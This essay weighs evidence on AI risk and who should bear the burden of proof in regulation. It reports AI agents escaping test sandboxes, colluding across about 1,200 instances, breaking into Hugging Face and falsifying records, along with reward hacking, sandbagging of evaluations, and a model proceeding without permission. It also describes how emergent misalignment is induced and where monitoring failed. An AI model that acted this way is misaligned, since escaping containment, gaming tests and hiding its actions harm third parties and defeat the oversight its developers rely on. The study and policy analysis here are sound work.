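*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original test set had only eight questions and that the team discovered the effect by accident. Eight questions are too few to show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The accident shows that the team was not looking for the effect, but a recorded prediction that failed would be stronger evidence that the result surprised them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenAI, which built the model,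 also call the effect surprising in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

Fine-tuning on code does not by itself make a model malicious. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on correct answers to the same requests and found no broad misbehaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that models trained on insecure code can still refuse direct harmful requests while behaving worse on open-ended questions. The training therefore does not simply switch off their safeguards, as a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round them) would.

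Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on wrong answers about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. They also produced the effect by rewarding a model for incorrect answers, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. They suggest that the training draws on something already present in the model. In a more realistic test, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

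### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour, including one they call a "toxic persona". Amplifying this feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Amplifying a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a training corpus for text linked to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. On this account, the model learned what villains are like from human writing, and fine-tuning on harmful answers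 made it act like one.

Li and colleagues reject this account. They ran 822 test prompts through the original model and measured how far each prompt's activations were from those of the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was to the data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They found no such pattern when they instructed a model to play an evil character. Rewriting the same training content in a different format, from advice to code or from code to advice, roughly halved the effect on average.

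Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well a model would score on particular prompts afterwards. But both teams already knew that this kind of fine-tuning has broad effects, and were predicting which prompts would get the worst answers. Li and colleagues' correlation is also between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using whichever layer of the model gave the best result. This work makes emergent misalignment less mysterious, but nobody has shown that researchers could have predicted it before seeing it.

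Some of the effect may not require harmful data. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, reports misaligned answers 5.9 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic tastes and 4.5 per cent after fine-tuning on scatological ones. It compares these rates with the 4 per cent that other researchers found after training on insecure code. Bad advice seems to have a larger effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27 to 35 per cent for models trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, although it used a different test.

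People who think opacity makes AI dangerous would have predicted something like this, since a small change in training had a large effect that nobody intended. But Barnett and colleagues expect AI's faults to resemble human ones, and a model that acts like a stock villain fits their view better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares's talk of alien drives. The experiments also show that training strongly influences how a model behaves. Sara Hooker, who leads the research institute Cohere Labs, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that people can steer a model very effectively towards whatever objective they want. The result therefore counts most against anyone who was sure that narrow training has only narrow effects, and does little to decide between confident optimism and confident pessimism.

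### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using weaker safeguards than in its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environments and reached the internet. Without any human directing them to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into part of OpenAI's own research network.

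OpenAI let in three outside investigators. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine earlier incidents in training or check OpenAI's account.

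In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had been very wrong about. She had underestimated how many agents took part, how much they communicated, how willing they were to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, and how hard they tried to falsify records of what they had done. She had also assumed that they wanted the answers to their test, but they had worked out how to get those within hours. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn more about an automated scorer, which they believed would also check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

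OpenAI afterwards traced the behaviour partly to training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating, which probably encouraged more cheating, and some had learned to work together and did so even when they were meant to work alone. They also rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. This explanation is provisional. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

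Much of what went wrong had little to do with opacity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Better procedures might therefore have prevented the intrusion without any mechanistic understanding. But OpenAI did not know what its training had taught the agents, and discovered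 only in retrospect that this sort of cheating had become more common during a training run.

The intrusion matches several predictions by people who worry about AI. The agents pursued high scores in ways their developers did not want. Some set aside their own tasks to collect access and information that might help the group, much as instrumental convergence would suggest. But they were apparently trying to pass a test, and there was no sign that they planned to take power. Cotra says they were not trying very hard to be sneaky, and some recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Barnett and colleagues had expected AI's faults to show up while people could still correct them, as this one did. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training.

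The intrusion should raise someone's confidence in a theory only to the extent that the theory made it more likely. Suppose a person gives a 20 per cent probability to the theory that present methods will produce AI that people cannot control, and thinks such an intrusion is twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. The odds on the theory rise from 1:4 to 2:4, which is a probability of 33 per cent. If the person thinks capable agents are equally likely to cheat like this either way, the probability should stay at 20 per cent.

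Cotra is more alarmed than that. She writes that, compared with the cheating people knew of six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, though nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. She also predicts that within six months leading agents will probably be capable of running a hidden operation of their own inside an AI company, which would be easier to test. She warns that agents that were trying to fool people might leave less evidence, so the next warning may be less clear. One reader of her essay suggests a simpler and less sinister description, in which the system tries very hard to finish its task and finds that communicating and hiding information help. Even if that description is right, the agents still broke into another company.

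### Correcting faults without explaining them

Wang and colleagues trained the model on 200 harmless examples, which fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents could find such remedies. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and power-seeking, in open models with about two to seven billion weights.

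For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program, which scored it on three to five tests. The agents never saw the test questions. Each test measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score after − score before)/(perfect score − score before)

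The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these results, which a low result on any one test reduces more than it reduces the ordinary average. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on the third, the ordinary average is 63 per cent but the geometric mean is only 43 per cent.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking (earning reward by cheating), 82 per cent for deception, 41 per cent for power-seeking and 26 per cent for flattery. For every fault, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had not optimised for, and the gains carried over to larger models. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

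The agents also did better than 28 human researchers who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. But the comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Another experiment, more important for people who worry about aligning ever stronger AI, used a model to train a slightly more capable one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72 per cent for the released version after Anthropic's full training.

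None of this required fully understanding why the faults occurred, though partial understanding helped. For example, some jailbreak defenses edited a direction in the model's activations that interpretability researchers had already linked to refusing requests.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only faults that existing tests can measure. They note that some faults may be too new or rare to have a test, or may appear only when an agent works for days. They also did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers caught and excluded these attempts, but note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

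The July intrusion shows why these limits matter. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced reward hacking more than any other fault, in a model with two billion weights. Reward hacking was also a main cause of the intrusion, where it took the form of hundreds of agents working together for days. OpenAI built a test for that behaviour only after the intrusion.

An optimist would have predicted that all ten faults would improve, but Yudkowsky and Soares could have too, because they accept that developers can train a model to behave well where people measure its behaviour. The study is therefore good evidence that developers can fix known faults cheaply, but weak evidence about hidden ones. A better test between the two views would be to plant a fault without telling the agents and see whether their methods also removed it.

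### Why experts still disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its tournament on existential risk with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It published the study in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the participants were 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century.

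The exercise changed participants' beliefs very little, though it should have brought the two sides closer together if one had simply lacked information. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in an article that Ethical Psychology summarises, concluded that neither missing information nor unfamiliar arguments could explain the disagreement, because the participants had seen a great deal of both. This counts equally against pessimists and sceptics who think the other side has not heard their arguments. The result is what one would expect if the two sides differ mainly in their fallback probabilities. But the study had only 22 participants and took place before most of the evidence described here existed. Rosenberg (2025) discusses the limits of the method in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

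Part of the disagreement is about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Suppose two people both put that chance at 30 per cent. One expects nearly all of the danger to come before 2100, and so gives about 30 per cent for this century. The other thinks the risk is the same every year. Over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, that person's estimate is

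1 − 0.7^(77/1000) ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7 per cent. Their forecasts for 2100 differ by a factor of eleven, although they agree on how likely a catastrophe is in the long run. Learning how today's models work would not settle that disagreement unless it also told them how fast AI will advance.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a newer survey, suggests that unfamiliarity matters more than the adversarial collaboration implies. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and got 111 responses. Their opinions fell into two clusters. People in one tended to see AI as a controllable tool, and to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. People in the other tended to see advanced AI as an agent that may develop drives for self-preservation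 and control.

The two clusters differed in what they had read. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

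The evidence for that is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship that Field also attended, and people interested in safety may have been more willing to reply. Field also had participants read a short text about AI, and their opinions barely changed. A short text is a weak test, but the Forecasting Research Institute's much longer exercise had a similar result. Sceptics could also point out that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about some standard machine learning concepts.

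Many of the experts were less divided than the two clusters suggest. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 per cent agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but worth guarding against could consistently do so.

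Safety researchers were also much more inclined than academics to believe that existing methods can produce AI that outperforms the best human scientists at science. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.57 and academics 2.40. An academic who doubts that deep learning will get that far has a reason to be less concerned that doesn't depend on how well anyone understands deep learning. That reason would weaken if systems built with present methods began to outperform leading scientists.

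## Who should bear the burden of proof

Governments have to decide what to require of AI companies while experts still disagree about the danger. They need a burden of proof, a rule for which side must produce evidence and what happens if it doesn't. People who argue about this rule often treat three questions as one: who has to give reasons for a belief, who has to gather the evidence, and what to do if the evidence never comes.

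### How ignorance bears on each question

Anyone who states a probability should give reasons for it. Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain why training would fail to produce safe goals, and someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent has to explain what will prevent one. Ignorance of how deep learning works makes both explanations harder, and it is not evidence for one side just because the other bears the burden of proof. Ngo made a similar complaint about people who treat whatever they cannot model as a reason to doubt the claim they think bears the burden.

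It makes sense for whoever can gather evidence most easily to do so. In a lawsuit, a company may have to hand over its records even though the other side has to prove the case. Ignorance of how deep learning works is a good reason to assign someone to gather evidence, because research can reduce that ignorance.

The third question is about what to do, and people can answer it without changing their beliefs. Jurors who think a defendant is 80 per cent likely to be guilty should acquit him, and they don't have to believe he is innocent to do so. The law lets some guilty people go free because punishing an innocent person is worse. Price's argument about unequal stakes is also about what to do, because it makes caution the default when the possible loss is far larger than the possible gain.

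The less people understand, the more often the default decides the outcome. Suppose a regulator examines 100 AI models and cannot reach a verdict on 60 of them, three of which are in fact dangerous. If the default is to allow release, three dangerous models reach the public. If it is to refuse, 57 safe ones do not. When a safe model is worth 1 and a dangerous one costs 99, allowing all 60 is worth

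57 − 3 × 99 = −240

and refusing them is worth 0. When a dangerous model costs only 10, allowing them is worth 27. A regulator who understood every model would have no undecided cases, and the default would never apply. A regulator who understood none of them would decide every case by default.

### Why developers might carry the burden

Some people who test AI models have been willing to let companies release any model in which outside testers find nothing wrong. This puts the burden of proof on the testers. They may find nothing because the model is safe, because they ran out of time or because the model detected that it was being tested, and the company releases it in all three cases.

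Developers are better placed to carry the burden of proof. They choose to build the system and they collect the profits, whereas anyone on Earth could suffer from a catastrophe. They also hold most of the information. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had six days at OpenAI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. The paper also quotes legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because opponents could use the documents in court.

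The burden of proof also affects how much people will know later. If a company can sell a model unless someone proves it dangerous, the company has little to gain from studying the model's dangers and may lose a product if it finds any. If the company has to make the case for safety, gaps in its understanding cost it money, so it has a commercial reason to fund interpretability research.

A developer that bore the burden of proof would have a commercial reason to produce flattering evidence, so someone else has to check what it submits. Safety researchers do not seem to do much of this checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and one person coded it, but if it is representative, the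 share of alignment papers citing such a check is unlikely to be above about 28 per cent.

### What drug law required

Drug law is the usual model for putting the burden on companies. In 1937 more than a hundred Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid. The next year Congress required companies to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. But a company could start selling if the agency did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days.

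In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept sending the application back because she found the evidence inadequate. Doctors then discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In 1962 Congress required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a new drug works, and to get FDA approval before selling it.

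Both laws required manufacturers to supply evidence that a drug was safe. The 1962 law also required evidence that it worked. Before then, a company could sell a drug if the regulator did not object, but afterwards it needed the regulator's approval. Neither law required anyone to explain how a drug works, so lithium could be approved without such an explanation. AI developers could therefore bear the burden of proof without having to explain how their systems work, if some other evidence would be enough.

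Drug approval is a limited precedent for three reasons. First, drug companies and regulators agree on what a good trial is, but AI developers have no equivalent. Second, the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions after weighing its benefits and risks for those patients, whereas people use a general-purpose AI model for almost anything. Third, a drug harms nobody while it stays in a laboratory, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A regulator who inspected models only when they were about to go on sale would have been too late to prevent that.

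Drug law also shows that caution can do harm. Approval takes time, so patients who would benefit from a new medicine have to wait for it, and some die waiting. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and done patients more harm than good. Other economists have disputed his figures.

### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

A drug company knows what it must do to win approval, but nobody can tell an AI developer what would prove that a very powerful model will not cause a catastrophe. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system. Critics conclude that a rule requiring proof of safety would in practice be a ban.

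A rule that demands proof beyond doubt amounts to a ban, which some people would welcome. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, openly calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Someone who asks only for evidence, but sets a standard that nobody can meet, is also asking for a ban and should defend it as one, including the harm caused by delay.

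Critics also point out that societies have usually regulated technologies after seeing them do harm. Cars were common long before governments required seat belts, and both American drug laws followed disasters. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of other computer systems.

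Learning from harm has worked well when the harm was limited, but it cannot work for a catastrophe that nobody survives. A record without accidents can also mislead. Casper and colleagues note that Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. There are precedents for acting early. American law began requiring licences for private nuclear reactors in 1954, before the country's first commercial nuclear power station opened. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions for combining the DNA of different organisms, although no such experiment had yet hurt anyone. They proposed stricter containment for riskier experiments, and the government later relaxed its rules as experience accumulated.

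AI companies now propose something similar, with standards that rise as models become more capable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoCom's Greek news report, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each set level of capability. For the first level, they would have to show mainly that people could still monitor the model. Such a rule would not ban models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous.

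To apply it, someone has to measure capability. OpenAI suggests starting from perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is calculated from the average loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model with an average loss of 0.7 has a perplexity of about 2, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and miss the improvement from reasoning step by step. A company could therefore make a model much more dangerous without crossing a threshold set on this measure, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to combine it with other tests. Outsiders also cannot check the figures OpenAI has published.

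Rising standards postpone the objection but don't remove it. If nobody can show that a model at the most dangerous level is safe, the rule becomes a ban at that level. Someone who accepts the assurance argument would find that reasonable, and developers would have years of work on weaker models to find better evidence. But the rule has to remain in force until then, when the company that wants to go ahead will have spent the most money and have the most to lose by stopping.

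### Asking for a safety case

A regulator can also ask for a safety case, which is easier to provide than proof. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where accidents kill people. Unlike a list of passed tests, a safety case requires the developer to state a claim, explain why the evidence supports it and let others look for gaps. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

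How much opacity matters depends on how a developer argues that a model is safe. If the argument is that the model is too weak to do serious harm, the developer needs tests that bring out everything the model can do, and GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed in some of its tests without being detected. If the argument is that the model could do harm but cannot escape its restrictions, most of the evidence concerns the restrictions, which people designed and can inspect, although they also need to know how hard the model might try to get around them. A third argument is that the model would not do harm even if it could. This argument depends most on understanding the model's internals, and developers will have to rely on it more as models become harder to contain.

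A regulator could respond to a failed safety case with restrictions short of a ban, such as letting the company use the model only in isolation, limiting who has access, or requiring a waiting period while others study it. The company could collect evidence under those restrictions and apply again. This works if the restrictions contain the model, so they need a safety case too.

### Asking sceptics how humanity survives

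In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to shift the first kind of burden, the duty to give reasons for a belief, onto sceptics. Most writers on AI risk describe how disaster could happen, and sceptics can dismiss these accounts as speculation. The paper instead asks sceptics to explain how humanity will survive, and argues that their explanations are speculative too.

They describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, although the talent and money going into AI make a lasting barrier less likely. Humanity might ban the research, but the ban would have to hold among rivals who each gain by breaking it. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, though AI systems with harmless goals may still compete with people for resources. Finally, people might reliably detect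 and disable any AI that does have a reason to destroy humanity, but this oversight relies on fallible humans and equipment, and small risks add up.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. If every safeguard has an even chance of working, the result is

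0.5^4 = 0.0625

or about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the risk is one in 10,000, and if each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties rule out the most optimistic figures, and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 per cent.

The exercise is useful because it makes sceptics state assumptions they might otherwise leave unexamined. To keep the total risk at or below 5 per cent, someone who gives an 80 per cent chance that extremely powerful AI never arrives must also give at least a 75 per cent chance that people would survive it if it did. A sceptic who has never thought about the chance of survival still needs to justify putting the total risk that low.

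Challenging safeguards one at a time cannot show that survival is unlikely. A person who gives each of four safeguards an even chance of working should be about 94 per cent confident that people will survive, even though they cannot say which safeguard will save humanity and may lose an argument about every one. A critic who dismisses twenty routes to catastrophe one at a time, without considering their combined probability, makes the same mistake in the opposite direction.

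The result also depends on which survival stories are listed. Cappelen and colleagues mention that several hostile AIs might hold one another in check, and treat this as a special case of oversight. Someone who listed it separately, gave it a 50 per cent chance and left the other figures alone would halve the risk to about 3 per cent. Because readers could add other survival stories, as Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge, the number listed cannot by itself support a figure like 5 per cent.

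The safeguards may also fail together, which would favour the pessimists, just as correlated steps make a chain towards catastrophe more likely. If it is equally likely that every safeguard has a 90 per cent chance of working or that every one has a 10 per cent chance, the risk that all four fail is about 33 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if each independently had a 50 per cent chance. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this by asking for the chance that each safeguard works given that the earlier ones have failed. A reader who uses the same figure for all four has probably not considered that condition.

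Their 5 per cent estimate covers a few thousand years, and much of that risk may fall in centuries when people know far more about AI. It is therefore not comparable with experts' usual forecasts for 2100. It also includes futures in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices.

Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident could persuade people to ban dangerous research, so a licensing system that prevents small accidents might make a final one more likely. People who accept this argument may have reason to prefer making companies pay for damage afterwards. That plan is risky because it needs an accident bad enough to change minds but not so bad that nobody can respond. The July intrusion led OpenAI to delay some of its training but did not lead to a ban.

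### Waiting for evidence or requiring it

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Rishi Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before they pursue "highly committal" policies to address it. It also proposes ways to get better evidence, such as research on how much AI adds to existing risks.

Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of proof can prevent people from ever getting the evidence it requires. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and large companies fund much of the research. They compare calls for more evidence about AI to 1965 testimony in which a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also complain that the 2024 article did not list the company ties of five of its seventeen writers.

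Those ties are a reason to check the article's reasoning carefully, but they do not refute it. The comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it sounds, because by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so people who asked for more evidence were resisting a strong case. There is no comparably strong evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, and saying so is accurate even if the speaker wants to delay regulation.

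The more useful part of the reply distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing evidence at a fairly low cost. They list fifteen examples, including registering advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, a government institute to study AI was the only one the United States had fully achieved as of February 2025.

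The two sides have since moved closer. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a new version published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it. Both groups would now make developers disclose more, and both see some reason to delay the most restrictive rules.

The two sides could still disagree about requiring companies to write a safety case. If nothing happens to a company whose safety case is poor, the requirement is a process rule, and ignorance is a reason to adopt it. The requirement is also substantive if a company cannot release its model without a good safety case, and ignorance then counts partly against it. Distinguishing process rules from substantive ones helps to decide who should supply evidence, but people still have to compare how bad each of the two mistakes would be to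 decide what should happen when the evidence is missing. A high standard for decisions that commit people to a great deal also applies to both sides, since few decisions would commit humanity to more than building a system that nobody could switch off.

### What developers had to show by December 2026

Only one of the documents in the table makes proof of safety a condition of going ahead, and it has no legal force.

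| Document | What developers have to provide | What follows if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Proof that convinces scientists, plus public support | The prohibition it calls for would stay |
| EU AI Act | Tests, risk assessments and incident reports | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
| California's frontier AI law | Disclosure of safety plans and serious incidents | Civil penalties |
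| Anthropic's scaling policy, version 3.0 | Disclosure of risks and safety plans | No promise to pause if rivals are close behind |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | A written argument for safety | A senior reviewer can stop the training |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside audit | Nothing that a court could enforce |

The EU AI Act comes closest to putting a legal burden of proof on developers. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have to test them, assess and reduce the largest risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more. But they do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, and to explain why in a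 report to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office can challenge that judgement.

California's law mainly requires disclosure. A company can break it by failing to publish a safety framework or by ignoring the one it published, but not simply by being unable to show that its model is safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with both laws. It covers released models and, in some cases, the risk that models used internally will get around human oversight. It leaves other risks from internal use to the company's own rules.

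Company rules have been stricter on paper, but companies can change them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early policies set conditions under which a company would stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. *All the lab's AI safety plans* records that in 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still required the company, at a certain level of capability, to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

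Anthropic's change shows the problem with a burden of proof that only one company accepts. If that company stops for lack of evidence and its rivals do not, a less careful developer may build the same dangerous system. This is a good argument for applying the burden to every company, but any company can also use it to excuse itself.

OpenAI moved in the other direction after the July intrusion. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documents should be required before anyone continues an advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard.

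*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the process. The documents have to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another member of staff then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders review the result, and each can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert. But the leaders who decide whether an argument is good enough all work for the company that wants to train the model.

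OpenAI has used its rules to stop a product, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company reports this decision and says that models now need a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. Mowshowitz, quoting the Wall Street Journal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, writes that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI therefore held the model back because it had found a problem. The new rules will face a stricter test when a model does well on every evaluation and the reviewers have to decide whether that is enough.

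The American government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, welcomed the accord but warned that one company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. Three weeks before the signing, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) had called for mandatory national rules based on capability.

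Two proposals from Anthropic show how much depends on the default. In October Politico obtained a draft bill the company had taken to Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than a billion dollars of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk. The draft drew a backlash, according to Gold's *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026).

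Under that standard, not knowing whether a model is safe favours releasing it. If an evaluator concluded that nobody could tell, they would not have found an imminent risk, so the government could not act.

Amodei's 30 November outline for legislation goes further. InfoCom reports that it would let the authorities block the training or use of a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Officials would not have to show that a particular disaster was about to happen. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, and would remain liable for damage even if they followed the rules. Anthropic plans to try a shorter wait of 14 days, and has delayed the first stage of training its next advanced model by at least six weeks.

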